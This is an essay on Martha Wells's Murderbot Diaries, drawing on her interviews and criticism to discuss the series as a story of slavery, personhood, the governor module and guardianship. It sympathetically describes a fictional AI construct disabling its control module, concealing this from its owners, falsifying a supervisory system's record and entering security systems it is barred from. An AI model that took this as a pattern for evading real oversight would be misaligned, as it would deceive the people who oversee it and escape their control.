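# Martha Wells on Murderbot as an enslaved person: ownership, the governor module and freedom

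## Why Wells calls Murderbot an enslaved person

The Murderbot Diaries is a series of science fiction novellas and novels by the American writer Martha Wells that began in 2017 with *All Systems Red*. The narrator is a security guard, part machine and part human tissue, that privately calls itself Murderbot and would rather watch television than deal with people. In April 2024 Wells gave the Jack Williamson Lecture, which Eastern New Mexico University holds every year (Liptak, *Machine revolt*). She said she had thought she was writing "a story about slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy", and found it very weird that some people had taken *All Systems Red* for a "cute robot story".

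*Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy* (Grossberg, 2025) reprints more of the lecture, including Wells's evidence. In a major review of the second novella, *Artificial Condition*, the reviewer had wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. One character in that novella is a ComfortUnit, which a company built for sex, and Wells said that maybe this was too subtle.

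Wells was born in Fort Worth, Texas, in 1964, studied anthropology at Texas A&M University and published her first novel in 1993, according to Locus' *Martha Wells* (2018). Most of her work before Murderbot was fantasy. *All Systems Red* won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novella, and Apple TV+ began showing a television version in 2025. The books had reached *Platform Decay* by 2026, according to Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Exploring Platform Decay with Martha Wells* (2026).

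### What the company owns

Wells described the premise in October 2022 on *Robot Bechdel Test*, an episode of the podcast Embedded. Murderbot is a construct, a sentient being made of machine parts and cloned human tissue, "enslaved by a company that is basically an insurance bond company". The company rents constructs to clients, for example to guard a mine or a survey team on an unexplored planet. A construct built for this work is called a SecUnit, short for security unit. Each one contains a governor module, a device that punishes disobedience with pain or death. Murderbot has secretly disabled its own, and in *All Systems Red* it has to reveal this to save a group of scientists it has started to like.

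The hosts asked whether that makes Murderbot a cyborg. Wells said that technically it does, but took this back when they pointed out that a cyborg usually starts out as a human. Murderbot did not start out as one, and its human tissue is cloned. It has only as much of this tissue as its job requires. In *Ask the Author*, a page of answers to readers, Wells says it did not seem logical for a SecUnit to have human parts with no direct use for its security function.

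Wells calls Murderbot an enslaved person, although the company manufactured it to be a guard. Hardly anyone would dispute the term if the company had kidnapped a man and rebuilt him as a guard. But Murderbot had no earlier life to steal, so Wells's case has to rest on what it is like now.

Wells's reason is that Murderbot is conscious, as are all the other SecUnits and ComfortUnits. On Life's Library's *All Systems Red* (2020), a book-club podcast, she told the writer Hank Green that the units are also "completely controlled", and she objected to people who describe the story as one in which Murderbot becomes conscious and then discovers television. In Semel's *Exclusive Interview* (2017), she had said that hacking the governor module gave Murderbot free will. The two statements are consistent if free will here means the power to act on what one already wants. On this account, the hack let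 an existing mind act on its own judgement by removing the punishment that had prevented it, and every SecUnit with a working module still faces that punishment.

Wells told Green that the company makes its units intelligent for profit, because more intelligent units can work more autonomously and so earn more. The company gives no thought to how that intelligence affects the individuals who have it. A SecUnit is smart enough to understand its own situation, and Wells traced Murderbot's anxiety and depression to that understanding. Green wondered whether Murderbot sees any injustice in its position or only finds it unpleasant, like a hailstorm. Wells disagreed, because she thinks Murderbot knows its position is wrong but doesn't expect the company to ever consider the matter morally.

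The company operates in the Corporation Rim, a corporate-ruled region of space where constructs are property and many humans work under contracts they cannot freely leave. Dr. Mensah, who heads the survey team in the first book, leads Preservation, an independent society outside the Rim. Preservation offers Murderbot a home, but its law requires a construct to have a human guardian. In a 2025 interview for Scientific American, *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, Clara Moskowitz suggested that the Rim is a dystopia and Preservation a kind of utopia. Wells rejected both words, saying that calling a place a dystopia excuses people from trying to fix it, and calling a place a utopia stops them from thinking about its faults. She said that some people in the Rim get by "mostly okay" and that people in Preservation still have prejudices.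 She sees Preservation as different because its people are working on their problems.

### How her wording changed

In two interviews from 2017, Wells described the situation without calling it slavery. She told Semel that the company "rented out" its SecUnits and that the heart of the story was "who gets to be a person and who doesn't". In The Verge's *Sci-fi author Martha Wells on writing a series about a robot*, she said she had made the line between robot and human thin enough to be obviously arbitrary, and that it existed for the convenience of people who wanted to make money from the robots. Renting out SecUnits, using a device to punish their disobedience and defining personhood to suit their owners still amount to slavery.

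In 2018 Wells came closer to calling Murderbot a slave. That April, she told Breaking the Glass Slipper about the novelist Ann Leckie's idea that the familiar plot in which an evil AI kills humans is basically a slave revolt, with the rebels cast as villains to excuse how the humans treated them. Wells was talking about a type of story, and she presented Murderbot as an exception to it, an AI that does not want to kill anyone. In July, in Amazing Stories' *Interview with Martha Wells, Author of The Murderbot Diaries* (2018), she named among her influences the novels of F.M. Busby, in which a corporate oligarchy has enslaved most of the population. That summer she still described Murderbot itself in terms of ownership. If it went to live with the human who had offered it a home, she said in New Books Network's *Martha Wells, "Rogue Protocol"* (2018), "it would still essentially be property".

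By April 2020, when Life's Library released the conversation with Green, Wells was directly describing the SecUnits' situation as slavery. She said some readers were "very resistant to seeing the SecUnit situation as being slavery". Green was surprised, since the characters say it out loud, and Wells agreed that several of them do, including Murderbot at a few points. Later that year, in Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *All About Murderbot with Martha Wells*, she said Murderbot had been "basically enslaved by the governor module". In the 2022 Embedded interview, she described the company as the enslaver, and in an essay for New Scientist, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, she writes of "human enslavers". The later phrasing is more exact because the module is only an instrument, installed by someone who rents Murderbot out.

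Wells's public language did become more explicit by early 2020, well before the lecture, but the idea seems older than the language. The 2017 interviews already contain most of its parts, and if the characters call it slavery in the books, Wells had written the word before she used it with interviewers. Its absence in 2017 means little, because those interviews were short promotional conversations about a story that many of their readers had not yet opened. Readers may have prompted the change, since in both 2020 and 2024 she brought up slavery to complain that people were missing it.

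It is less certain that readers were ignoring it, as she said in the lecture. Green's explanation was gentler. He said that Murderbot is sarcastic about everything, and that the first book especially shows the slavery without conveying the size of the injustice. Wells partly accepted this, and said that the later stories have Murderbot confront its feelings more. The comedy was also deliberate. She told The Verge that she wanted a contrast between the frightening, faceless machine the human characters see and the funny, engaging personality inside. Readers who are charmed by Murderbot are responding to something Wells intended, even if they miss what she thinks the book is about.

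### A person, and not a human

Calling Murderbot enslaved implies that it is a person, and Wells is firm that it is, but also that it is not human and doesn't want to be. She told Amazing Stories that she had seen a lot of fiction about AIs that long to become human, such as the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and wanted to write an AI with no interest in becoming human and no particular interest in revenge. She told Breaking the Glass Slipper that sentient AIs are people, though "they may not be human people".

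Her characters also argue the point. In the fourth novella, *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot tells Dr. Mensah that it does not want to be human. Mensah replies that many humans will not understand this, because they assume that anything that looks human must want to become one. Murderbot calls that the dumbest thing it has ever heard. *Murderbot* (2022), a Tor.com essay by an autistic critic, quotes this exchange. The critic is deeply relieved that the series never turned into a story about becoming human, and argues that Murderbot comes to see that it can be a person anyway. In *All Systems Red*, even Gurathin, who fears Murderbot and is the member of the survey team most hostile to it, thinks of it as "an angry, heavily armed person who has no reason to trust us", a line highlighted in *Life Lessons From a Murderbot* (2023).

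Wells separates being a person from being human, so Murderbot's claim to freedom does not depend on how closely it resembles a human. This distinction also explains her impatience with readers who ask why the bots don't do this or that. She told Embedded that readers want the bots to be too human, and that the answer to such questions is often that they are not human.

Her example concerned ART, the artificial mind of a research ship, which befriends Murderbot in *Artificial Condition*. "ART" is only Murderbot's nickname for it. Machines in these books have strings of numbers for names, which are the hard addresses they use to communicate. The address is the first thing they see when they connect, so Murderbot has known ART's name since they met. A reader had wondered whether Murderbot would ever ask ART its name, hoping for the scene from human stories in which a friend finally confides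 a true name.

Wells still makes her machines understandable to readers. She told Embedded that she agrees up to a point when people say her non-human characters seem very human, because she expects sentient minds to have a lot in common. That does not mean her characters will behave like people from twenty-first-century America. Murderbot also resembles humans because its makers designed it to deal with them, it has never lived in a society of machines, and it learned how to behave entirely from humans. In 2025 she told Scientific American that Murderbot's human neural tissue makes it subject to anxiety and depression, while ART, which has no such tissue, is not.

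Wells has not offered a test for personhood. Green asked her whether Murderbot's wish to protect its clients is its own or something the company programmed into it. Wells said she didn't think she had ever settled that in the text. She added that human brains have programming too, which makes people want food and sleep, and asked whether a machine's is so different. This comparison works well enough against the claim that built-in desires rule out personhood, since that claim would rule out humans too, but it doesn't establish which machines are people. Wells can stipulate in her fiction that constructs are sentient, but she told Scientific American that "machine intelligence", her term for a sentient artificial mind, does not yet exist in the real world and that ChatGPT is not an example of it.

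### Wells's own mind

Much of what readers recognise in Murderbot comes from Wells herself. In 2018 she told New Books Network that she had problems with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder and had put them into the character. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Martha Wells* (2020), she said she had also put in her own anger and frustration. In Locus' *Martha Wells* (2024), she called Murderbot's interior voice "very similar to my own" and said the character let her write directly about anxiety and depression. A magazine profile excerpted in Elezea's *How Murderbot Saved Martha Wells' Life* (2024) paraphrases her as saying that she put more of herself into Murderbot than into any other character.

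Wells did not set out to write an autistic character. She told Embedded that she doubts human diagnoses apply to Murderbot, since it is not human. She also said that part of its perspective is just how her own mind works, and that she is not neurotypical. In 2025 she told Scientific American that she had not known she probably had autism until readers started asking how she had managed to portray it. Some critics go further. Anderson (2024), in *I Don't Want to Be Human*, compares the governor module to masking, the effort autistic people make to hide their traits.

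Wells thinks many people see themselves in a SecUnit because its feelings are specific. The more specific a character's feelings are, she argues, the more readers find their own in them, though writers often assume that a generic character is easier to identify with. That would help to explain why readers accept Murderbot as a person so quickly, since by the end of the first page they have learned its particular dislikes and worries. But their acceptance can show only so much, because the mind they recognise is largely human. The same readers might have found it much harder to accept a construct with stranger thoughts. In the New Scientist essay, Wells says that one of her goals was to think about what a machine intelligence would actually want, and concedes that there is no real way to know. Green had joked to her in 2020 that there would never be a SecUnit around to say she had got it wrong,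 and she agreed.

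## The governor module and what Murderbot does without it

The governor module controls a SecUnit through the threat of punishment. Wells told Embedded that the module punishes any deviation from an order, and she writes in her New Scientist essay that even an attempt to disobey can bring pain or death. Murderbot compares the pain to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out", a line that the Tor.com essay *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) quotes.

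Wells doesn't explain in interviews how the module detects disobedience, but the books explain some of it, and *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis 2021) collects the relevant passages. The module seems to enforce some standing rules by itself. A SecUnit has to stay within a hundred metres of a client, or else, Murderbot says, the module "would fry me". Murderbot adds that a unit couldn't get around this by killing a client and carrying the body with it, because even the module would detect that. Other offences are detected through surveillance. A SecUnit has to speak respectfully to its clients, even when they are about to get themselves killed by accident. If it is rude, HubSystem, a computer system that supervises the unit, could log the remark and trigger the module. Punishing rudeness doesn't protect clients, which suggests that the module isn't meant only to keep them safe.

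The module does not stop a unit from wanting things. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot meets a ComfortUnit with a working module, owned by a woman named Tlacey. The ComfortUnit suggests killing all the humans. Murderbot suspects that Tlacey supplied the words, but it thinks the feeling behind them is real and directed at Tlacey. It asks whether she knows that the ComfortUnit wants to kill her, and the ComfortUnit says she does. Tlacey keeps it anyway, presumably because she trusts the module. The ComfortUnit also sends Murderbot malware, in which Murderbot later finds the message "Please help me".

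So a unit under the module still has a will, but can act on it only where no order or rule applies. In the same novella, Murderbot learns that four ComfortUnits, with no orders to act, once walked into a massacre to try to save the people and SecUnits still alive. An owner can close most such gaps by giving another order. In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), Murderbot says 93 percent of its behaviour was controlled.

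The books also contain a cruder device, the combat override module, which turns a SecUnit into what Murderbot calls a "gun puppet". It takes over the unit's decisions, whereas the governor module lets the unit make its own decisions and punishes it for the wrong ones. In *Home* (Wells, 2021), a short story set after *Exit Strategy*, Bharadwaj, a member of Mensah's survey team, writes that the only choice constructs ever get is "obedience or pain and death". Bharadwaj calls this mental slavery and says that contract labourers are at least free to think their own thoughts.

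The ComfortUnit is evidently free to think about killing Tlacey, but a unit under threat has to spend much of its thinking on the threat. Wells told Green on Life's Library that Murderbot has not had very long to think its own thoughts without worrying that the module will kill it. In the New Scientist essay she describes a constant fear that any "wrong or suspicious move" will bring instant punishment. A unit can learn which moves are wrong, but it can only guess which ones will look suspicious, so it has to avoid many things nobody has forbidden, and a module could control it this way for years without ever punishing it.

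After Murderbot disabled its governor module, the device could no longer hurt it, but it stayed on company contracts. Wells told Green that Murderbot stayed because it feared the unknown, and that she was drawing partly on the agoraphobia she had growing up. When a reader asked in the Science Fiction Book Club interview how Murderbot escaped its programming, she replied that its programming was less of an obstacle than inertia and its own fears "from a lifetime of abuse".

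### What the hack removes

Murderbot disabled its module after a massacre at a mine called Ganaka Pit, where it lost control of its systems and killed many of its clients. The company retrieved it, partly erased its memory and installed a new module. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot says it hacked that module so that the same thing would not happen again. In *Artificial Condition*, it discovers that the massacre was caused by malicious code from a rival mine, meant to delay a shipment. The code spread further than intended, and the machines at the mine attacked the humans and each other.

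Wells told Smart Bitches, Trashy Books that she sees Murderbot's decision to hack the module as the result of everything that had happened to it, with the massacre as the last straw. The company's memory wipes cannot fully erase what human neural tissue remembers, so the effects of these experiences built up. Then Murderbot got hold of code it was never meant to see and, with some research, worked out how to disable the module.

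Slocombe and Dennis find it puzzling that Murderbot could hack its governor module. A unit needs some freedom of action to remove the module that limits that freedom, and a competent designer would surely have made tampering the first offence the module punished. They suggest that the module may not have recognised what Murderbot was doing, or that anyone with the right code could switch it off. The books don't settle this, and the plot depends on the hack being possible.

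The hack ended the automatic punishment, but the company still owned Murderbot and could hunt it down if it ran. Wells writes in the essay that Murderbot did not know whether it had anywhere to go. So it kept guarding clients and pretended the module still worked. The pretence also affected how it sorted people. Murderbot always lists "humans" and "augmented humans" separately, which the humans would not do. Wells explained to Green that people with implants had a better chance of noticing the hack, and Gurathin, who has implants, does find out.

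In "Compulsory", a worker named Sekai falls down a mine shaft, and HubSystem orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a safety bot is on the way. Murderbot can tell that the bot will arrive too late, so it goes down and saves Sekai, then alters HubSystem's record so that the rescue appears to have been ordered. A working governor module would have prevented the rescue, but even without one, Murderbot has to pretend that it is following orders.

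### Why the owners expect a massacre

Humans in the series assume that a SecUnit without a working module will start killing people. Wells told Breaking the Glass Slipper that this expectation is the reason for the strict control. In the New Scientist essay, she says the belief has more to do with guilt than anything else. The enslavers know on some level that it is wrong to treat sentient constructs as disposable tools. They also know that they would be full of rage and want vengeance if someone did this to them, so they expect vengeance from the constructs.

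Bharadwaj writes in *Home* that humans tell themselves constructs are not aware of their predicament. But an owner who fears a SecUnit's revenge contradicts this by more or less admitting that the SecUnit has a grievance, since something unaware of its predicament has nothing to avenge.

People can fear a rogue SecUnit for reasons other than guilt. It has energy weapons in its arms, and a fault in its systems could make it deadly even if it resented nobody, as happened at Ganaka Pit. Ephraim, a councillor on Preservation in *Home*, does not dispute that Murderbot is a person, but he asks Mensah whether she can separate that person from the purpose it was made for, which is a reasonable question about someone built as an armed guard. Wells told Embedded that the media in Murderbot's world spread the idea of the killing rampage. Guilt may explain why owners believe it, but many other people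 probably got the idea from the media.

The enslavers' guilty motive for believing that rogue units are dangerous doesn't make the belief false. The ComfortUnit does want to kill its owner, and Wells writes that Murderbot is angry too and that this anger underlies much of its story. The enslavers are right about the rage, but wrong to assume that rage at an owner must lead to a massacre of everyone. Murderbot's conduct refutes the claim that every rogue unit kills, though one unit's conduct doesn't show how many others would act the same way.

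Wells has sympathetic characters raise the objection that SecUnits are dangerous. Bharadwaj is planning a documentary to win constructs more protection, and she warns that glossing over how dangerous SecUnits can be would make the argument look ridiculous. She adds that they are "every bit as dangerous as humans". Mensah first thinks that humans can't fire energy weapons out of their arms, but then reflects that they hire someone to do it for them, or enslave a construct.

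The better reply to an owner who fears a SecUnit without a governor module is that the module does not prevent massacres. Murderbot's only known mass killing, of its clients at Ganaka Pit, happened before it had hacked its module, when someone else's code got past the company's controls. It later disabled the replacement module so that it would not kill like that again.

### Television

Murderbot first uses its freedom to search the feed, the Corporation Rim's version of the internet, which it had never done without human oversight. In the essay Wells describes it as "immediately overwhelmed by choices", because it had never made its own decisions about how to behave. Among much else, it finds downloadable entertainment. It chooses this comforting escape from a painful life over a killing rampage, and says of itself, "As a heartless killing machine, I was a terrible failure". By the opening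 of *All Systems Red* it has spent about 35,000 hours, or four years, free of the module's control, and has filled nearly all of that time with serials, films, books, plays and music.

Murderbot first watches shows as a distraction, but it also learns from them. Its contracts at mining colonies had shown it humans only at their worst, and those humans often hurt constructs too. The serials gave it context for human behaviour and for its own emotions. Wells told Smart Bitches, Trashy Books that it had regarded the people on screen as almost a different species from the ones it worked for. When it meets humans it likes, it starts to see parallels with the shows, such as a team whose members support each other. In *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI* (2021), a WBUR interview that KBIA republished, Wells says it also draws on adventure serials when it has to plan a rescue. She argues in the essay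 that entertainment did much to help it turn a mental escape into a bid for real freedom, because it learned from the shows about a wider world and how to get around in it.

Murderbot's television watching is Wells's answer to the question of what a machine intelligence would want, which she admits nobody can know. In the WBUR interview she said that media had been an escape from her depression and anxiety, so it was easy to imagine a mentally tortured being doing the same "to stay sane". Wells reached her answer by imagining herself in a SecUnit's place, as the enslavers in her books also do, but they predict revenge.

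Wells's prediction is kinder, and she has the advantage of having been anxious and depressed, as Murderbot is. But Murderbot wants television while it is in a bad situation, and its liking for serials might have more to do with that situation than with being a machine. In 2018 Wells told Breaking the Glass Slipper, more cautiously, that Murderbot mostly wants to be left alone to figure out what it wants. That claim is harder to dismiss as projection because it leaves Murderbot to decide.

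### Two scholarly readings

Slocombe and Dennis, a literary scholar and a computer scientist, treat the module as a design problem. They distinguish three points at which a governor could restrict an artificial mind: when it conceives of an action as a possible solution to a problem, when it desires that action as the preferred solution, and when it performs the action. They conclude from the ComfortUnit scene that Wells's module restricts only performance, and does so imperfectly, because the ComfortUnit can still ask Murderbot for help that might get Tlacey killed. They also treat the module as separate from the foundation of the unit's thinking, since Murderbot can switch it off and go on thinking.

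Slocombe and Dennis then compare the governor module with the machine-ethics research of the time. Their main example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a proposed component for autonomous weapons. The targeting system suggests a target, and the governor vetoes the attack if it would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. If the target is acceptable, the governor chooses the weapon and the manner of attack to limit collateral damage. Engineers like a separate governor because they can keep it simple enough to check, however complicated the rest of the system becomes. The drawback, which Slocombe and Dennis take from work by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, is that all of the system's ethics then depend on one part, so an attacker knows which part to target.

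The comparison is useful mostly for showing how the two devices differ. Arkin's governor blocks an action before it happens, and it would work just as well on a machine that felt nothing. Wells's module usually lets the unit act and then hurts it, which is pointless unless the unit can suffer. Slocombe and Dennis note that the company fits modules to constructs but not to bots, which it controls through their programming. The company's control of constructs therefore depends on the sentience it ignores in its treatment of them. The module also has little to do with ethics. GrayCris, the corporation that tries to murder Mensah's team, uses constructs to kill for profit, and Slocombe and Dennis observe that a module imposes whatever rules its controller chooses. They end by suggesting that a real governor might ensure ethical behaviour, while a fictional one might control and manipulate.

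Anderson starts from the readers who recognised Murderbot as neurodivergent, and compares the module to masking. The parallel rests on Murderbot's sense of itself and its relations with the humans around it. In both cases someone suppresses their own responses because other people will punish them for showing them. The parallel is weaker for the module itself, which an owner installs and which can kill. It is closer after the hack, when no device controls Murderbot but it has to act like an ordinary SecUnit all day to avoid scrutiny. Petra Mayer of NPR Books made a similar point in the WBUR piece without mentioning autism, saying that the series speaks to everyone who has had to "put on a face just to survive in society".

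Wells does not appear to have endorsed either reading. She has come to accept that she is neurodivergent, which is part of what Anderson's reading depends on. The Cultural Gutter's *I didn’t know how non-neurotypical I was until Murderbot* (2025) takes its title from her video interview with New Scientist. But saying that Murderbot thinks the way she does is different from saying that the governor module stands for masking. She came closest in 2020, when Sarah Wendell of Smart Bitches, Trashy Books raised the theme of being trapped by obedience. Wells added that people can also be trapped by their own fears, and compared the feeling to adolescence. She said there are things a person wants to do and could do, but something stops them, and for humans "that something is usually yourself". She called that the metaphor she had been going for.

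## Why Murderbot refuses a kind owner and a human guardian

At the end of *All Systems Red*, Dr. Mensah buys Murderbot from the company. According to Menendez (2022), a librarian who studies speculative fiction, she does it out of gratitude and because Murderbot's life is at risk if the company finds out about the hacked governor module. Murderbot asks what it will be doing if people aren't shooting at it. Mensah says that on Preservation, with her as its guardian, it would live with her family on a farm and could study anything it wants. Murderbot thinks this over, slips away in the middle of the night and sneaks onto a spaceship, leaving a note for Mensah, whom it calls its favourite human.

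Some readers have asked Wells why Murderbot doesn't just go with Mensah. In 2018 she told New Books Network that under Mensah's offer it would "still essentially be property". In 2020 she told Green on Life's Library that staying would have been "like trading up to better captors", because Mensah's team would not have seen Murderbot as a free person. When Green asked whether the offer was patronising, Wells agreed that it was, a bit. Murderbot was looking for an equal footing and no longer wanted anyone else to make its decisions.

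"Property" is a strong word for what Mensah had in mind. An owner can sell a thing or use it for profit, whereas a guardian is supposed to act for the good of the person in their care, and Mensah told Murderbot that she hadn't bought it for protection. But both can overrule the person they are responsible for, which seems to be what Wells means by "essentially". Murderbot makes the same comparison in the novella when it says that "guardian is a nicer word than owner".

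Wells doubts that Murderbot put any of this into words when it left. She told Green that fear had kept it on company contracts, but by then it had seen the station, the maps and the transport schedules and realised that it could manage. It had also walked around without its armour and found that nobody looked at it. She called leaving a leap of faith. The television version gives Murderbot a clearer motive. In the final scene, quoted in SFRA Review (2026), Murderbot says that it doesn't know what it wants, but it doesn't want anyone to tell it what it wants, "even if they are my favorite human". The novella ends with a similar thought.

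Menendez points to another reason in the book, which is that Murderbot thinks it would have to change on Preservation and do things it didn't want to do, such as talk to humans as if it were one of them. Murderbot would still object to this if Preservation had no guardians, because the life Mensah offered was a good life for a human.

Mensah meant well, and Wells likes her, but Wells told Wendell in 2020 that Mensah had "a bit of the savior complex" at first and thought she knew what was right for Murderbot. In *Murderbot, an Autistic-Coded Robot Done Right* (2022), an autistic critic recognises the situation from a life full of non-autistic people who decide what is best for the critic without ever asking.

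### What Murderbot has at each stage

Wells's objection is easier to judge if we distinguish four conditions: having no working punishment device, having a kind owner, having a legally required guardian, and controlling one's own life.

| Stage | Working punishment device? | Owner | Guardian | Control of its own life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hack | Yes | The company | None | Almost none |
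| After the hack, still on contracts | No | The company | None | Only in secret |
| After Mensah buys it | No | Mensah, who is kind | Mensah, if it goes to Preservation | Some, under her guardianship |
| Travelling alone | No | Mensah, on paper | None in practice | Yes, while nobody recognises it |
| Back on Preservation | No | None, as Mensah sees it | The law still requires one | Most of it |

Mensah's purchase of Murderbot makes it much safer but does not settle who runs its life. She had a good reason to act quickly, since the company might have discovered the hack, but she still made the decision for Murderbot.

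Murderbot gains the most control by leaving, and it uses that control to find out what it likes. Wells told Liptak, in *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, that over the novellas Murderbot concludes that it likes helping people, being right and figuring things out. She said the company had distorted security into something like a prison guard's work, and Murderbot works out which parts of the job it wants to do. It ends up protecting people, which is roughly what the company built it for, but it now chooses whom to protect and can stop.

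In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot comes back to rescue Mensah, whom GrayCris has kidnapped. Wells stressed to Wendell that Murderbot was "free and clear" by then and had no obligation to Mensah. Mensah had just bought Murderbot when she first invited it to Preservation. When the team invites it again after the rescue, Pin-Lee, one of its members, gives it fake identity cards and money so that it can leave if it wants to. She wants it to know that it is "not some kind of prisoner or pet". Menendez thinks this influences Murderbot's eventual decision to trust them.

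### The guardian law

Wells has discussed Mensah's offer in interviews, but the details of the law behind it come from the books and their critics. The novelist K. Eason writes in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* that the guardian is there to help the construct navigate society, ostensibly for the construct's comfort, though Eason thinks it is for the humans' comfort too.

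A fair argument for the law is that newly freed constructs know little and could find a guardian useful. Wells told Green that Murderbot had mostly experienced mining camps and the terminals where it changed ships. In 2026 she told Wendell that someone who has been controlled all their life has never had to learn "what's a good idea and what's not", and so gets an idea and simply does it. She was explaining why Three, another freed SecUnit, wanders off in the middle of a mission.

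Other people's safety matters too. Wells said in 2020 that Preservation's station security was horrified to have a "living murder machine" on the station. In her story *Home*, Murderbot gets into Station Security's systems, which it isn't supposed to access, and sends Mensah official requisition forms for weapons, including a gunship nearly the size of a station's transit ring. Mensah knows it is joking, but a councillor who didn't know Murderbot might reasonably want a human to answer for it.

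Neither argument justifies compulsory guardianship for every construct. Preservation can offer guardians to constructs that need help and let them decline, and it can address danger with rules about weapons and break-ins that apply to anyone who is dangerous. Constructs also aren't the only ones unfamiliar with Preservation, since Wells told Wendell in 2026 that some of the humans there came from other places. As Eason describes it, the law applies to constructs because of what they are, regardless of how well a particular one can manage by itself.

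Eason objects that a guardian who cares about a construct's feelings still has supervisory control over it: "There might not be a governor module, but there's not freedom, either." That is true, but a guardian who cannot hurt Murderbot has much less power over it than the module had. How much less depends on what the guardian may forbid. A guardian who only signs forms would be a nuisance, but one who could stop Murderbot from leaving the planet would be close to the captor Wells describes.

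Preservation has not settled the legal status of constructs and bots. In *Exit Strategy*, Mensah tells Murderbot about a small movement for full citizenship for constructs and high-level bots. In *Home*, she reflects that SecUnits are neither bots nor humans and so fall between the existing protections, and she says the problem will not go away "until bots have full autonomy". Mensah, who would be Murderbot's guardian, seems to agree with much of the case against guardianship.

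### Asking first

In the first scene Wells wrote for the series, Murderbot is lying badly injured in its cubicle, the compartment where it repairs itself, when Mensah knocks on the door to ask whether it is all right. Wells told Green that this was a "transgressive action". She told Embedded that the moment Mensah decides to open the door and just talk to Murderbot was the heart of their relationship.

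Wells explained Mensah's thinking to Wendell in 2020. Mensah had known intellectually that there was a person inside the armour, because she knew how companies make SecUnits. But she hadn't worked up the nerve to make contact, possibly because she couldn't tell whether it wanted any. Then she saw it talk a terrified colleague, Volescu, to safety, and decided to treat it as another member of the team.

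Mensah recognises Murderbot as a person well before she learns to ask what it wants. When she knocks, she acknowledges that it might not want company, but it is hardly free to send her away, since she is a client and it is still pretending to have a working governor module. Being treated as a person can also be unwelcome. Her invitation to stay in the crew area horrifies Murderbot, and Wells told Wendell that Murderbot would sometimes prefer not to be seen at all.

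By the time of *Home*, Mensah has learned to let Murderbot make its own choices. When a journalist startles her, Murderbot sees her shaking and says she can hug it if she needs to. She declines because she knows it doesn't care for hugs. She looks at its shoulder so that it can choose whether to meet her eyes. Even in her own thoughts, she corrects herself for calling it Murderbot, a private name it has never given her permission to use. She decides that all she can give it is room and time to make its own decisions in a relatively safe place. Then she asks whether it actually wants anything on the requisition forms, and it says it wants small drones.

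Wells read *Home* aloud at the Williamson Lectureship in April 2024. According to Locus' *2024 Williamson Lectureship* (2024), she said that she had always been interested in bodily autonomy and ownership, and that this was a reaction to trauma from emotional and mental abuse when she was younger. In her lecture she summed up Murderbot as "a story about bodily autonomy and being able to choose your own future".

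Murderbot exercises bodily autonomy most clearly in *Artificial Condition*, when the research ship ART offers to surgically alter its body so that it can pass as an augmented human. Murderbot accepts the changes it needs for the disguise but refuses a more drastic plan. Wells told Liptak she thought it was important for ART to offer Murderbot the option to look more human, and for Murderbot to say no. Surgeons and engineers had presumably worked on its body many times before without asking.

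Murderbot itself offers freedom to other constructs. It shares the code that disables a governor module with Tlacey's ComfortUnit, even though that unit has tried to stop or kill it. In *Exit Strategy*, it offers to free a CombatUnit, a construct built as a soldier, while the CombatUnit is trying to kill it. Nobody could weigh such an offer properly in the middle of a fight. Menendez quotes Murderbot's admission that it was hard to come up with "a decent argument for free will", because change is terrifying to someone who has always had orders.

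It does better with Three, whom it meets in the novel *Network Effect* while another corporation still controls Three. Murderbot needs help to save its humans, so it sends Three a long file containing the code and its own memories, which show who it is and what its life has been like since it got free. Menendez points out that Three gets the code before it has agreed to anything, and could use it and leave. Three frees itself and helps. Murderbot plainly wants something in return for the code, but it has given up its means of insisting on it. Mensah's first offer could not do that, because she made it as Murderbot's owner.

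### Freedom that depends on other people

The writer Amritesh, reviewing the television series for Strange Horizons, argues that freedom involves more than who gets to decide. On this view, autonomy is relational and depends on what other people are willing to recognise as well as on a hacked module. Amritesh distinguishes hacked freedom, which Murderbot has to defend every moment, from granted freedom, which everybody assumes. Others could still take Murderbot's freedom away.

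The idea that Murderbot becomes free by leaving faces a serious difficulty. Murderbot can travel alone because strangers take it for a human, and its independence would end if a company recognised it. In Wells's account of the departure, it realises that people "don't know what I am here". When it later lives on Preservation Station, it chooses "SecUnit" as its public name rather than Rin, the human name it had travelled under. It can do so only because enough people there will accept a SecUnit.

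Amritesh goes further and says that personhood *is* recognition from those who benefit most from denying it. That can't be right if personhood means more than legal or social standing, because a company that refused to recognise its SecUnits would then wrong nobody, since they wouldn't be persons. The same review describes Murderbot as conscious and capable of suffering whatever its contract says. Recognition is better understood as something Murderbot is owed because it is already a person, and needs in order to live openly as one.

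Recognition doesn't guarantee respect for a person's decisions, either. Amritesh compares two versions of a scene in which Murderbot, about to lose control of itself, tells the team to kill it. In the novella they hesitate, and it shoots itself. In the series they refuse because they won't treat it as disposable, and it shoots itself anyway. The team is right to value its life, but Murderbot is trying to protect them from what it might do and has to act against the wishes of people who care about it. A loving guardian could overrule it in the same way.

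In Wells's account, Murderbot's freedom leaves room for other people, because it wanted to be on an equal footing with them. She told Green that by the end of the fourth novella it is established "to its friends and to itself" that Murderbot can take care of itself. As she tells it, Murderbot had to leave first, because its friends would have gone on seeing it as dependent if it had stayed.

Community has become more prominent in the later books. In May 2026, Byrd (2026) asked Wells how she balances it with independence and ownership, in *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What's Next for Murderbot*. Wells answered that society has somewhat imposed the nuclear family on people, and that they do better in larger groups that take care of each other, including extended families and groups of friends. She said that in *Platform Decay*, the worse a place felt, the more signs of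 community there were.

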